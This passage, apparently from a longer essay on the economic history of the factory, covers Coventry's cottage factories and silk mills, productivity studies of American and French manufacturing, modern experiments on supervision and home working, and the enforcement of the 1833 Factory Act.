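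The Cash brothers' houses are an ambiguous case for another reason. By 1862 the firm had turned the top-shops into one large factory, according to Historic England's *Cash's Lane, Coventry, West Midlands*, and it survived when many others did not. But it also switched from ribbons to frillings, woven labels and name tapes, according to the Science Museum Group's *J. & J. Cash Ltd*, and either change could have saved it. Marx wrote that the struggle ended with the complete ruin of the 300 cottage factories, but the shafts in Sidwell's street still ran from house to house at the end of the century.

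### Silk from the Derby mill to the power loom

Jones uses the history of British silk from 1700 to 1870, including Coventry's, to test rival explanations for the rise of the factory. He concludes that silk manufacturers adopted factories mainly because of technology, rather than because of the transaction costs that Williamson stressed or the chance to exploit workers.

The industry is a good place to test these explanations because two of its stages developed differently. Before anyone could weave silk, a throwster had to twist the fine filaments into thread. Thomas Lombe's water-powered mill at Derby, the early factory with 300 workers, made organzine, a strong thread used mainly for warps. Thomas Cotchett had built a three-storey silk mill on the same site in 1701 and failed, but Lombe succeeded, and others copied his mill in towns such as Macclesfield and Stockport. Silk mills were expensive.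 One in Somerset cost between £20,000 and £30,000, far more than any family of outworkers could have raised.

Weaving, by contrast, stayed in homes and small workshops for another century. As late as 1838, families with five looms or fewer owned 97 per cent of London's roughly 10,500 silk looms. Yet weavers handled the same costly material as throwsters and had at least as much opportunity to steal it. If preventing theft had been the main reason for factories, merchants should have gathered the weavers together long before. The difference was that only throwing had a powered machine that worked well. Weaving factories spread along with power looms, and by 1850 every silk-weaving factory in the official returns had some.

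That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the factory inspectors were responsible only for works that used mechanical power, so factories with only hand looms would not have appeared in their returns. In the Gloucestershire woollen trade, for example, manufacturers began putting hand looms into large weaving shops around 1828 to break the weavers' combinations, an early form of trade union. Jones sees a parallel in the silk town of Macclesfield. These cases support Marglin, because the owners wanted control and had no new machine that required them to bring the weavers together.

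### Did power require a factory?

Jones's evidence suggests that silk factories seldom flourished without powered machinery, but in Coventry powered looms ran for years without a factory. This counts against Landes if his argument is that engines by themselves forced people to work outside the home. It is weaker evidence against his argument about costs, because nobody has shown that a cottage power loom made ribbons as cheaply as one in a mill. Langlois takes the cottage factories as a sign that it was "just barely possible" to combine central power with putting-out. That seems to understate the success of a system that had perhaps half of the city's power looms, though it is fair given how briefly the system lasted.

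The case also supports Marglin's argument only in part. Berg notes that Marglin himself cites the Coventry weavers as an example of technical change outside the factory. They worked without an overseer, but they still depended on merchants for silk, patterns and sales, and on someone else for the engine. Charles Bray, a Coventry freethinker and supporter of co-operatives, argued in 1863 that the weavers of each square could have become masters of their own trade by running their affairs jointly.

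Ribbon weaving may have been unusually easy to power at home. Each loom could fit in an attic and run or stop without holding up the others. Cotton spinning needed carding machines and other preparatory equipment in the right proportions, so a shaft through a row of cottages would have solved only part of the problem. Coventry's weavers were also well organised, and Berg credits the city's corporate traditions with helping its artisans survive. The purpose-built blocks were tested for even less time than the converted rows, since Green's houses were barely finished when the treaty was signed.

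## Measured gains in American and French factories

Nobody recorded how much ribbon a Coventry cottage loom made compared with one in a factory, but officials in the United States and France surveyed thousands of individual plants between the 1790s and the 1890s. Economic historians have used these surveys to estimate how much of the growth in productivity came from machines and how much from the organisation of work.

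### American workshops that grew without engines

To separate the effects of organisation from those of powered machinery, a 1984 study by the economic historian Kenneth Sokoloff compared American manufacturers that had no water or steam power. Using returns from the manufacturing censuses of 1820 and 1850, he compared artisan shops, where a craftsman and perhaps an assistant or two made the whole product by hand, with larger establishments. The larger ones produced more from a given amount of labour and capital, although growing beyond a fairly modest size brought no further gain. Since neither group had powered machinery, the most likely cause was that the larger establishments divided the work among specialised workers.

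Margo (2014) argues in *Economies of Scale in Nineteenth Century American Manufacturing Revisited* that this result depends on how the census takers counted owners. Sokoloff believed that they had counted employees but left out owners who worked alongside them, so for 1850 he added one worker to every establishment. That makes little difference to a business with 20 workers but doubles the recorded workforce of a one-person shop. Suppose a shop that reports one worker adds $500 a year to the value of its materials, and a business that reports 20 adds $10,000, which is $500 per worker in both cases. After the correction, the figure falls to $250 for the shop but only to $476 for the larger business, which then appears nearly twice as productive.

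Margo argues that the correction is unjustified for the censuses of 1850 to 1880. The instructions for 1860 told census takers to include the labour of a producer working on his own account. In 1850, 83 per cent of manufacturing establishments had a single owner, so if census takers had usually left such people out, many businesses would have reported no workers, but fewer than 1 per cent did.

To measure the effect of size, Margo uses a standard formula in which value added *V* depends on the number of workers *L*, the capital *K* and a term *A* for everything else:

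*V = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ*

If *a* and *b* sum to more than one, doubling both labour and capital more than doubles output. Margo finds sums above one in most years, even for establishments without power, when he includes Sokoloff's extra worker. When he leaves that worker out, the sums for establishments without power are below one in every census year. In one estimate for 1880 the sum is 0.911, so doubling labour and capital raised output by only 88 per cent.

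Margo agrees that small shops understated their labour, but gives a different reason. The shops reported the number of people usually present, which left out temporary helpers. Among shops that reported a single man working all year in 1880, 43 per cent had employed more people at some point. Allowing for this raises the sum only from 0.911 to 0.928.

He did find gains from size in 1870 among establishments with 2 to 50 workers that used water or steam power, but not among those without it. These gains shrank and became statistically insignificant when he allowed for the number of months each establishment had operated. Part of the apparent advantage of larger establishments was that they stayed open for more of the year.

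That finding also weakens Sokoloff's evidence for 1820, which Margo does not test directly. The early censuses recorded neither months of operation nor daily hours, so a business whose people worked longer would look more productive. Clark's British figures for weekly output have the same problem. The census takers also did not ask whether the owner set the hours, so some of the larger establishments may have been workshops rather than factories. Even if Sokoloff's gains were real, they could have come from specialisation, longer hours or closer supervision.

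### Hand and machine methods, task by task

A more detailed source records working time directly. In 1894 the United States Congress asked for a comparison of hand and machine production, which the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, published in 1899. It ran to almost 1,600 pages and covered 626 manufactured products. For each product, his staff listed every operation under a modern machine method and an older hand method, with the workers, tools, power and time it required. Wright had no way to summarise so much material. Atack, Margo and Rhode digitised and summarised it in *Mechanization Takes Command?* (2022).

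The entry for steel garden rakes shows how the survey worked. Six men in one plant made a batch of 300 rakes in 16 operations, and Wright's staff converted the times to minutes per dozen. Cutting the iron with water-powered shears took 2 minutes and 24 seconds. Inspecting the rakes and overseeing the plant, which was one man's job, took 24 minutes. The staff then matched the machine operations with the hand operations that did the same work.

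Atack and colleagues analyse 4,405 of these matches, excluding products whose hand methods used any water or steam power. On average, the machine method took 17.2 per cent of the hand method's labour time, so an hour's work produced nearly six times as much. But only 55 per cent of the matched machine operations used any steam or water power. By comparing powered and unpowered operations within the same product, they estimate that power cut the time by a further 65 per cent.

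To find power's share of the total gain, they average this effect over all the operations, including those without power. Power then multiplies output per hour by about 1.77, and everything else multiplies it by about 3.28. Together these give the total of 5.8. Because the two effects multiply, Atack and colleagues compare their logarithms:

*share due to power = ln 1.77 ÷ ln 5.8 ≈ 0.57 ÷ 1.76 ≈ 32.5 per cent*

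This figure may be too high, because owners had most reason to install power where they expected to save the most time, and some of those operations might have become much faster anyway. A specialist in the history of technology who had not seen the survey therefore sorted the words describing the operations by whether machines could feasibly do them by the end of the century. Machines could do "cutting" and "sewing", but there was little prospect of mechanising "finishing" or "overseeing". When Atack and colleagues use this classification, instead of the owners' decisions, to predict which operations had power, the share falls to 23.5 per cent. The margin of error is wide enough to include the higher figure.

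Organisation accounts for only part of the rest, which also reflects better hand tools and machines that workers drove themselves. In a separate estimate, Atack and colleagues attribute 16.3 per cent of the gain to a finer division of labour, about 2 per cent to large production runs and 2.6 per cent to shorter working days. Most of another 10 per cent reflects the age of the hand records, which were on average 27 years older than the machine records. About a third remains unexplained. Atack and colleagues do not present these figures as causal, since firms that divided work finely may have differed from others in ways that Wright's staff did not record.

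Wright's staff looked for the most modern machine plants, so the sixfold gain is probably larger than the typical one. A matched sample also cannot include work that existed under only one method, which is a more serious problem for the debate over supervision. The machine plants had dropped 329 hand operations and added 3,275 new operations. Many of these were supplying power, inspecting goods or overseeing workers, and on average the new work took more time than the plants saved by dropping the old. The matched operations therefore exaggerate the total saving in labour and leave out much of the labour spent on supervision. If overseers made other people work faster, the figures include that benefit, but nobody can separate it from the other causes of the gain.

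### French cotton mills after mechanisation

*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) compares French cotton-spinning mills surveyed in 1806 with those in a manufacturing census of about 1840. All the mills in the 1806 survey already spun by machine, so the comparison shows how the industry changed after adopting machines but leaves out the initial gain over the hand wheel.

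Metallurgy and paper milling serve as comparisons for cotton spinning. Both industries had operated in plants for centuries, because ironmasters needed furnaces and papermakers needed water power, and both adopted important new techniques in this period. Ironmasters began to replace charcoal with coal, and papermakers installed the Fourdrinier machine, which formed the paper mechanically. They could fit these changes into existing works, whereas cotton spinners had to work out how to run a new kind of plant.

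| | Cotton spinning, 1806–40 | Metallurgy, 1811–40 | Paper milling, 1794–1840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants in the first survey | 340 | 470 | 520 |
| Reported growth in output per worker | 82% | 68% | 33% |
| Yearly growth near the bottom (10th percentile) | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Yearly growth near the top (90th percentile) | 1.0% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Plants that survived to about 1840 | 5% | 37.7% | 11.8% |

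The growth figures are differences in logarithms, which understate large increases when read as percentages. A difference of 0.82 means average output per worker in cotton spinning rose to about 2.3 times its earlier level. In metallurgy it roughly doubled, and in paper milling it rose by about 40 per cent. Output means revenue adjusted for price changes. For the early surveys, Juhász and colleagues had to estimate revenue from quantities and typical prices, so the totals are less exact than they look.

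The narrowing productivity gap between cotton mills is stronger evidence that reorganisation mattered than cotton's average growth, which was only slightly faster per year than metallurgy's. In 1806 a cotton mill near the top of the range produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one near the bottom. By 1840 the ratio was 3.2, mostly because very unproductive mills had disappeared. In the other two industries, good and bad plants improved at more similar rates.

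Juhász and colleagues attribute this mainly to the closure of badly organised mills and their replacement by better ones. Replacement seems to have mattered at least as much as closure, because only about 17 of the 340 mills survived. Even if every survivor came from the more productive half, nine tenths of that half had gone too. Some of these apparent closures may be mills that changed hands, because the match relies on the owner's name unless the commune had only one mill. But of the communes with a single cotton mill in 1806, only 13 per cent still had one in 1840.

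The mills' buildings give the most direct evidence of what owners had to learn. A cotton mill had to carry power to every floor, withstand the vibration of the machines, and be wide enough for a spinner to work between two mules. Cotton dust also made fire a constant danger. Juhász and colleagues have the dimensions of 59 French mills. Those from before 1820 had up to seven storeys, and their shapes ranged from long and narrow to square. Later mills mostly had about three storeys and were roughly twice as long as they were wide. Mills with a similar design were also the most likely to survive. The sample is small and probably favours larger, better-known firms.

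The age of the mills supports the same conclusion. In 1806 newer cotton mills produced about 78 per cent more per worker than older ones, and the gap changed little when Juhász and colleagues allowed for the type of machine or the number of spindles per worker. If owners had mainly needed practice with the machines, the older mills should have been ahead. Owners who built later could copy better layouts that were hard to fit into existing buildings. Newer mills may also have had better-made machines of the same type, which the survey would not show. By 1840 newer mills no longer had an advantage.

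Cotton mills in 1806 were also more productive when they were close to one of the best mills in the country, even compared with others in the same département. Nearness mattered much less in the other industries and, by 1840, in cotton too. Owners seem to have learned from their neighbours. In Toulouse, for instance, local businessmen hired English engineers who had come to build someone else's mill.

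Together, these findings are good evidence that factories needed organisational knowledge as well as machines, but they do not show how much supervision contributed. Every mill in both surveys had already gathered its workers in one place, and neither survey recorded how owners managed them. A well-planned floor would raise output with or without an overseer. As a rough substitute for management records, Juhász and colleagues use strikes, which were about 30 per cent more frequent in textiles than in the comparison industries. They treat this evidence cautiously because workers strike for many reasons. Some French cotton workers in the 1820s and 1830s struck for shorter hours and for time wages in place of piece rates. These strikes show conflict over how mills paid and used their workers, but not which method produced more yarn.

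### Three ways to run an American spinning mill

Even mills that used similar machines could be managed very differently. In *Living Standards and Development Paths*, Schneider (2025) compares three systems of cotton spinning in the United States between 1790 and 1840.

Samuel Slater, who had worked in England for Arkwright's partner Jedediah Strutt, helped set up a spinning factory in Rhode Island in 1790. His mills relied mainly on frames, which spun continuously like Arkwright's machine. He recruited whole families. Women and children worked in the mill, men usually farmed, and parents disciplined their own children. Slater hired no overseers until 1800 and at first imposed no fines, probably because families had heard how harsh British mills were. In the 1830s, managers took over disciplining the children. They hired more overseers, fined workers for lateness and bad work, and barred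 fathers from coming in to supervise their children.

The mills at Lowell in Massachusetts also used frames, but on a much larger scale and alongside power looms. Their workers were mostly young single women, who had to live in company-approved boarding houses and go to church every week. They could lose their jobs for drinking, swearing or dancing, even outside the mill. Supervision inside the mill was less strict. Before the 1840s the pace was slow enough for short conversations and an occasional rest.

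Lowell's owners had other ways to discipline workers. They paid women more than other New England employers did, and they agreed not to hire anyone another mill had dismissed, though they sometimes broke the agreement when workers were scarce. A woman therefore had a lot to lose if she was dismissed, which may be one reason overseers did not need to push her to work hard.

Around Philadelphia, smaller firms competed with one another and made finer yarn, often on mules. Many mule spinners were British immigrants. A spinner set his own pace and hired and punished the children who assisted him. Workers complained of harsh supervision, and witnesses told a state inquiry that children were punished for falling asleep at work. Women who tended frames there earned about 25 cents a day in 1840, compared with 40 to 50 cents at Lowell, although lower local prices made up part of the difference.

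The mills of Rhode Island and Lowell show that the frame did not determine how owners managed the people who tended it. But Schneider measures the quality of jobs, including pay, hours, safety and autonomy, rather than output per worker, so his evidence cannot show whether parents, overseers or boarding-house rules got the most yarn from a frame. The systems also differed in more than management. Philadelphia had experienced mule spinners, while Lowell had wealthy investors and plentiful water power. A Philadelphia owner could not simply adopt Lowell's discipline, because he had different machines and workers and many more competitors.

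### Why the credit cannot be divided

If owners chose machines and management methods together, it may be a mistake to ask how much each contributed. Geraghty (2007), in *The factory system in the British industrial revolution*, argues that machinery, process monitoring and quality control were complements, meaning that each was worth more to a firm that also had the others. In his account, owners watched workers both to get more effort from them and to make sure they balanced quantity against quality and care of the machines. This develops Mokyr's point about the weakness of piece rates.

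An invented example shows how complementarity affects shares of credit. Suppose a mill's weekly profit depends on whether it has new machines and whether anyone supervises the work, as follows.

| | No supervision | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Old machines | £10 | £11 |
| New machines | £14 | £24 |

Buying machines and hiring overseers together raise profit by £14. If the owner buys the machines first, they add £4, and supervision then adds £10, or 71 per cent of the total. If he hires overseers first, they add only £1, and the machines then add £13, or 93 per cent. Of the £14, £9 appears only when the owner has both, and nothing about the mill determines how to divide that £9 between them. Averaging the two orders would credit machines with £8.50 and supervision with £5.50, but that is only a bookkeeping rule. With quality control as a third practice, there would be six possible orders.

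We can still ask what would happen if the owner changed only the machines or only the supervision. Dismissing the overseers would cost £10 a week in the mill with new machines and £1 in the mill with old ones. Both figures are correct, but neither measures the value of supervision in general, because that value depends on the machines.

Geraghty's evidence, drawn from archives and studies of individual firms, is that British firms that adopted one of these practices tended to adopt the others. Complementarity would produce this pattern, but so would a few rich or capable owners who adopted every improvement, whether or not the improvements helped one another.

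Wright's survey contains a similar pattern. Plants used power in 48 per cent of the machine operations that corresponded one-to-one with hand operations, and in about 80 per cent of cases where they had split the work into several operations. Part of this difference arises because Atack and colleagues count a group of operations as powered if any one of them was. But that way of counting cannot explain why the figure was also 74 per cent where a plant had merged several hand operations into one. Plants evidently tended to reorganise work and apply power to it at the same time. The gain that Atack and colleagues credit to power may therefore have depended partly on the reorganisation, and the gain from reorganising may have depended partly on power.

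## Modern experiments on supervision, nearby and at a distance

Mill owners usually bought new machines and hired overseers together, so historical surveys cannot show what supervision achieved by itself. An experimenter can keep the equipment the same and change only the rules or the place of work. Economists have done this with typists, telephone agents and bus drivers, whose output is easy to count.

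### Workers who chose to be penalised

Clark claimed that piece workers needed discipline because they could not keep themselves working. One way to test this is to offer workers a penalty for slacking off the next day, with nothing in return. Only those who expect to slack off should be willing to accept it. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, offered such a penalty to data-entry workers in Mysore, India.

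The workers sat in an office typing information from scanned images. They earned 0.03 rupees for each accurate field, plus a small fee for turning up. On randomly chosen days they could set themselves a target. If they reached it, they got the usual rate for everything they typed, and if they missed it, they got half that rate. Someone who set a target of 5,000 fields and typed 4,900 would earn 73.5 rupees for them instead of 147. There was no bonus for reaching a target, so setting one could raise a worker's pay only by making her work harder.

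The main results cover 102 workers over eight months. When they were at work and had the choice, they set a target 36 per cent of the time. About one worker in six never did, while a quarter did at least 60 per cent of the time. The offer raised average output by 2 per cent, which implies about 6 per cent for those who took it up. In a separate test, a one-third increase in the piece rate raised output by 11 per cent, so Kaur and colleagues calculate that the targets raised output as much as an 18 per cent pay rise would.

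In the Mysore experiment, the researchers also randomly assigned workers to a Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday payday. Output was 8 per cent higher at the end of a worker's pay week than at the beginning. Outworkers had shown a similar pattern, with slow Mondays and long Fridays, but the weekend could not explain the pattern in Mysore because paydays fell on different days. The workers who sped up most on paydays were also the most likely to set targets. Being offered the chance to set targets raised their output more than it raised other workers', by a difference equal to 9 per cent of average output. The other workers showed no measurable gain.

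This is better evidence of weak self-control than anything in the mill records. Fear of rate cuts, the rival explanation for the mills, would give nobody a reason to volunteer for a penalty on low output. Confusion is also unlikely, since workers averaged 93 per cent on a quiz about the contracts. However, if self-control is the problem, people should be keener to commit themselves the evening before work than that morning, and on average they were not. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers waited to see whether the network was running properly. Workers with reliable computers did set targets more often in the evening, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after the prediction had failed.

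The support for Clark is nevertheless limited, because the workers chose mild discipline. Judging from the averages, a typical self-imposed target was about 2,700 fields, roughly half a normal day's output. This was much milder than losing a day's work for arriving five minutes late. Kaur and colleagues also imposed targets on some days. The two higher targets raised output by about 4 and 6 per cent but did not raise earnings significantly, because workers missed them more often and lost half their pay when they did. Discipline set by an employer can therefore raise output without much benefit to workers, even where they benefit from discipline they set themselves.

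In a survey at the end of the experiment, about 70 per cent of the workers said that rules against absence would help them come to work more often, but 24 per cent disagreed. Kaur and colleagues argue that when employers cannot tell which workers need discipline, those who don't may have to accept it anyway. On this view, legal limits on hours or monitoring could make workers better off. Clark's idea that workers in effect hired their bosses may be true of only some workers in the same mill.

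### The same job at home and in an office

Everyone in the Mysore experiment worked in an office, so it could not show how the office itself affected their work. For *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development* (2023), Atkin, Schoar and Shinde set up their own data-entry business in Chennai to find out. They asked applicants whether they preferred to work at home or in the office, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. In the main phase, 124 people started work at home and 111 in the office.

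Both groups had the same laptops, tasks, managers and pay. They had to work 35 hours a week, and the software prevented them from working longer. Office staff worked from nine to five on weekdays. Home workers came in on Mondays to hand in work and collect more, but otherwise chose their own hours. Every 15 minutes the laptop's camera took a low-resolution picture to check that nobody else was doing the job.

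People assigned to work at home typed fewer correct entries per minute, by 18 per cent measured in logarithms, or about 16 per cent in ordinary terms. Two thirds of the gap was there on the first day, and the rest developed later because office workers learned faster. On difficult tasks, such as copying handwriting, the gap was 30 per cent. These figures measure output per minute, so longer hours cannot explain them as they could Clark's figures for weekly output.

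Without random assignment, researchers could easily have missed most of this effect, because people who preferred to work at home were about 12 per cent faster in tests before the job began. The table converts Atkin and colleagues' estimates into relative speeds on the job, where 100 is the speed of people who preferred the office and worked there.

| | Assigned to the office | Assigned to home |
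|---|---|---|
| Preferred the office | 100 | 87 |
| Preferred home | 116 | 90 |

Working at home reduced speed by 13 per cent among people who preferred the office and by 23 per cent among those who preferred home. The difference between those two losses is less certain than the overall effect, because each group was small. If everyone had got their first choice, home workers would have looked only 10 per cent slower than office workers.

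The people with the most to gain from working in the office were thus the least inclined to choose it. This complicates Clark's argument, which implies that workers who struggle at home would seek out a stricter workplace. The pattern was strongest among people with children, other family care duties or low family incomes. Many of them may have known they would type more slowly at home but wanted or needed to be there.

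In an early phase of Atkin and colleagues' experiment, 40 of the 50 people who had asked to work from home but were assigned to the office left as soon as they heard. The researchers then introduced a bonus of about a week's earnings for completing the first week. After that, people who had been denied their choice were no more likely to leave than those who had got it. Like the higher wages in the mills, the bonus led people to accept a workplace they would not have chosen.

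The experiment does not show exactly why workers were more productive in the office. Most of the gap came from home workers typing more slowly, and only a small part from their leaving the keyboard and mouse idle for slightly more of the time. Colleagues, managers nearby and fewer distractions could all have helped in the office. A lack of data on the home workers is a less likely reason, because the software recorded speed, errors and pauses in both places. Although the camera could show if someone else was typing, it could not prevent interruptions, such as from a child.

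Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024) found direct evidence of such interruptions in an experiment with 1,670 households in West Bengal. When they offered women short data-entry jobs, 15 per cent accepted an office job and 48 per cent accepted one they could do at home while looking after children. Interruptions made the home workers less productive. But many of these women would not have taken the office job, so comparing output per hour misses much of what home work offered them. Working at home also helped some of them move into jobs outside the home. Mokyr similarly points out that the factory took away a family's chance to earn money and look after children at the same time. National income figures leave out that loss, although they include the extra cloth that factories produced.

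### Why home workers did better at Ctrip

The best-known experiment on home working reached the opposite result. In 2010 the Chinese travel agency Ctrip wanted to save on office space in Shanghai but feared that its young call-centre staff would shirk at home. *Does Working from Home Work?* (Bloom, Liang and colleagues, 2014) describes the company's nine-month trial. About half of the 994 employees in two departments volunteered, and 249 of them qualified. A lottery sent those with even-numbered birthdays home for four days a week. The home workers' performance rose by 13 per cent compared with the volunteers who stayed in the office, with no fall in the quality of their calls.

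James Liang, who co-wrote the paper, was Ctrip's co-founder and chairman. That gave him an interest in the outcome, but the assignment was random and the figures came from the company's ordinary call records.

About 9 of the 13 points came from more time on the telephone, because home workers took fewer breaks and sick days, and only 4 came from handling more calls per minute. The Chennai experiment measured speed and capped hours, so its loss of 18 per cent is best compared with Ctrip's 4-point gain in calls per minute. The difference is still large, and several features of the two trials help to explain it.

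To qualify at Ctrip, volunteers needed broadband, a private room and at least six months with the firm, so they had already learned the job and the habits of office work. In Chennai most people were new to the work, and many lived in crowded homes. Ctrip's Shanghai staff said that home was quieter than the call centre, whereas in Chennai the office was probably quieter.

Ctrip's home workers also had much less freedom than those in Chennai, who did only 46 per cent of their work during normal office hours. Ctrip kept the office's fixed hours and much of its monitoring for people working at home. They worked the same shifts as their teammates, under a team leader in the office, and could not work extra hours on their own. A central computer sent them calls and recorded when they logged off for a break. About half of their pay depended on performance.

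We cannot tell from the trial whether this remote discipline made home working succeed. The office staff had the same shifts, computers and pay, so those features cannot by themselves explain why people did better at home. They may have prevented the losses that managers feared, but to find out, Ctrip would have needed another group working at home without fixed shifts or computer records.

When the trial ended, Ctrip let people choose again. About half of the home workers returned to the office, and roughly two thirds of the volunteers who had been kept in the office stayed there. Loneliness was the main reason. People who had performed badly at home were especially likely to go back, and the gain from home working rose to 22 per cent. Choice improved the match between people and places at Ctrip but made it worse in Chennai. One likely reason is that Ctrip's employees chose after months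 of experience, whereas the Chennai applicants chose before trying the job in either place.

Working from home at Ctrip also halved the rate at which people quit, but home workers were about half as likely to be promoted as office staff who performed equally well. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the company saved about $2,000 a year per home worker, two thirds of it on office space.

### Trucks and minibuses

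Drivers work out of an overseer's sight, so transport shows what happens when monitoring becomes possible where it was not before. In the 1980s, American trucking firms began fitting on-board computers that recorded how a truck was driven, including its speed. Some also reported its location. Until then, a firm that owned a truck could see when it arrived but not how hard the driver had run the engine. A driver who owned his truck had good reason to look after it, because he paid for the wear himself.

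The economists George Baker and Thomas Hubbard found that as the computers spread, drivers became less likely to own the trucks they drove. Firms could now check how an employee treated a company truck, so they had less need to rely on owner-drivers. Baker and Hubbard studied existing firms rather than running an experiment, so the firms may have had other reasons to change. Still, the finding fits Mokyr's point about piece rates and the care of machines. It also shows that better monitoring can lead firms to replace independent workers with employees, even when the work is done away from the firm's premises.

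Drivers of matatus, the minibuses of Nairobi, give the vehicle's owner an agreed sum and keep the remaining fares, much as a knitter paid rent for a frame. This gives drivers a strong reason to work but little reason to spare the vehicle, because the owner pays for repairs. Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer installed tracking devices in matatus and randomly chose which owners could see the data on a mobile app (*Monitoring in Small Firms*, 2024). An earlier version, *The Impact of Monitoring Technologies on Contracts and Employee Behavior* (2019), reports that the trial covered 255 minibuses and that the devices tracked location, daily productivity and safety. Owners in the comparison group had the same devices but had to wait six months for the data, so any difference between the groups came from what owners knew and not from the equipment.

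Owners who could see the data asked drivers for a smaller payment in return for more effort and less risk, according to a summary of the research by CEPR, a network of economists. Drivers worked longer hours and did less of the risky driving that leads to repairs. The owners' costs fell, their profits rose, and some appear to have expanded their businesses.

An invented example shows how both sides could gain. Suppose a short cut over a rough road brings in an extra 300 shillings in fares but adds 500 to the expected repair bill. The driver keeps the 300 and the owner pays the 500, so the driver takes the short cut. Once the owner can see the route, the two can agree that the driver will avoid the short cut and pay the owner 400 shillings less. Each of them is then 100 shillings better off.

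The owners' gain is clearer than the drivers'. Monitoring let owners demand more of drivers, but owners asked them for less money in return. Drivers also worked longer, so whether they were better off depends on what they earned in the extra hours and how much they minded working them. Passengers did not necessarily become safer, because the driving that damages a vehicle is not always the driving that endangers people.

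### Moving people or moving information

These experiments bear on Mokyr's broader argument about where people work. An employer can bring workers to a central place, which requires travel and a building, or leave them where they are and send them materials, instructions and any information needed to manage the work. Mokyr argues that the choice depends on the relative costs of these options and the benefits of having people in one place. Cheaper communication therefore may not lead more people to work at home if travel also becomes cheaper or the work changes so that people need to be present.

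In early factory towns, getting to work was a burden for the workers. Mokyr notes that evidence given to Parliament in 1831 and 1832 repeatedly mentions people who lived an hour's walk from the mill. But employers could hardly learn from a distance how a weaver was working. The worsted inspectors could report the length of a hank but not how the spinner had spent her day. An employer who wanted to control the pace of work or the care of a machine had to be there, or pay an overseer to be.

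Suppose that today it costs £10 a day to bring a worker to an office, including her journey and desk, and £4 to send her work home and check it. Home working then saves £6. If she produces £50 worth of work a day in the office, home working is more profitable as long as her output falls by less than £6, or 12 per cent. On these invented costs, the Chennai typists should work in the office and the Ctrip volunteers at home. Cheaper monitoring would raise the limit a little, but even free monitoring would raise it only to 20 per cent. For many jobs, whether monitoring changes how much people produce at home matters more than what it costs.

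Whether monitoring can raise home workers' output depends on why they produce less at home. If they log off early or take long breaks, a computer can record it and the employer can act on it. But more data won't solve the problem if they work slowly because a child needs attention or the street is noisy. In the Chennai trial, the employer already had minute-by-minute records, and office workers were still more productive. Neither that trial nor Ctrip's compared monitored home workers with unmonitored ones, so they cannot show how much monitoring affects output.

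Langlois's table of ways to organise production had no example of dispersed workers under process monitoring. Ctrip's agents and Nairobi's drivers are now examples. Because information about their work was easy to collect, an overseer no longer had to be present, but Ctrip's agents did not gain the control over their hours that the old outworkers had. The Chennai typists could arrange their week much more freely, but their employer had a camera in their homes, where a mill overseer's authority had not usually reached.

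Remote monitoring can therefore replace the building and also extend discipline into the home. How much discipline it brings depends on how the employer uses the information. The Indian employer used its records mainly to count work and confirm who had done it, and let people choose their hours. The Chinese employer used similar monitoring to keep everyone on the same shift.

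## The Factory Act of 1833 and the homes it left out

Gathering workers in one building made it easier for an employer to watch them, but it also let a visiting official see how he treated them. Parliament first made effective use of this in 1833, when it provided for four inspectors of textile mills. It left most homes and small workshops alone until the 1860s.

### Why the earlier laws failed

An Act of 1802 had told magistrates to appoint visitors to the mills every year, but most neglected to do it. Later Acts offered informers half the fine. Hutchins and Harrison (1911) explain in *A History of Factory Legislation* that this failed too, because outsiders had no right to enter a mill. Only the workers could inform, and anyone who did could expect to lose his job and find no other in the district. The spinners who hired their own child assistants also gained from the long hours, so they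 had less reason to inform.

Competition made it hard for employers to shorten the working day on their own. A doctor named Thackrah described how one manufacturer with urgent orders cut the dinner hour by five minutes and other mills copied him. The cut grew to ten minutes, and then people had to eat breakfast while they worked. An owner who restored the old breaks would have lost money to his rivals, so some owners wanted a law that bound everyone. When a government commission considered appointing inspectors in 1833, it observed that the manufacturers who favoured the idea mostly wanted to bring other mills' hours down to their own.

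### What the Act required

The *Factories Act 1833* applied to mills that used steam, water or other mechanical power to work cotton, wool, flax, hemp or silk, but not to lace factories. Nobody under 18 could work in the mills it covered at night, or for more than 12 hours a day or 69 a week. Children under nine could not work in them at all, except in silk mills. Those under 13 could work at most nine hours a day (ten in silk mills) and 48 a week, and they had to attend school for two hours a day. Parliament phased in the limit for this group over 30 months. It set no limit on adults' hours.

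An inspector could enter a mill at any hour when it was running, question anyone under oath, and order the owner to keep a register of the children and their hours. At first he could also make binding rules, try offenders himself, and fine them between £1 and £20. His assistants had much less power. They could enter the schoolroom and the office, but not the rooms where people were working.

One clause relied on the mill being a separate building. If a child under 13 stayed in a room with machinery for more than nine hours, the owner was liable even if nobody could prove that the child had worked. This rule could not have worked in a cottage, where children lived beside the loom.

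### Proving a child's age and hours

Many parents did not know their children's ages or lied about them, and England had no general registration of births until 1837. The Act therefore required a surgeon to certify that a child had the ordinary strength and appearance of a nine-year-old. Hutchins and Harrison report that cow-doctors and dentists signed certificates, and that families sent an older child to the surgeon and a younger one to the mill. A Glasgow boy visited one doctor after another and sold the certificates for a shilling or two. The inspector for Manchester responded by choosing which surgeons could certify and advised them to keep duplicate certificates and check them against the children in the mill.

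Working hours were hard to prove because the legal working day ran from 5.30 in the morning to 8.30 at night. An owner could send children out and call them back at different times, so an inspector never saw the whole workforce together and could not tell how long anyone had worked. Neighbours could see lit windows if a mill ran too late, but not whether a particular child had gone home. Parliament solved this in stages. By 1853 all women and children in a mill had to work within the same twelve hours, so an inspector could prove a violation by finding them there at any other time.

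The best-known inspector was Leonard Horner, a former linen merchant who took charge of Lancashire in 1836. In reports extracted on The Peel Web, he admitted that mills soon heard when an inspector was nearby, and that one under-age child had probably been absent or hidden during earlier visits. In *Leonard Horner*, Martin describes him as strict but reluctant to prosecute. He preferred to extract promises, partly because many magistrates were manufacturers who might acquit on a technicality or impose a trivial fine. In 1844 Parliament took away the inspectors' power to try cases, which was fairer to the accused but left the inspectors dependent on these magistrates.

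Penalties could be light. An undated list of prosecutions at The National Archives includes a Burnley employer who paid £3 plus £1 in costs for employing two young people without surgeons' certificates. One summons against him was dropped "in consideration of the state of trade". Still, the factory inspectors answered to the Home Secretary, whereas the worsted inspectors had worked for the manufacturers.

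### Did the Act reduce child labour?

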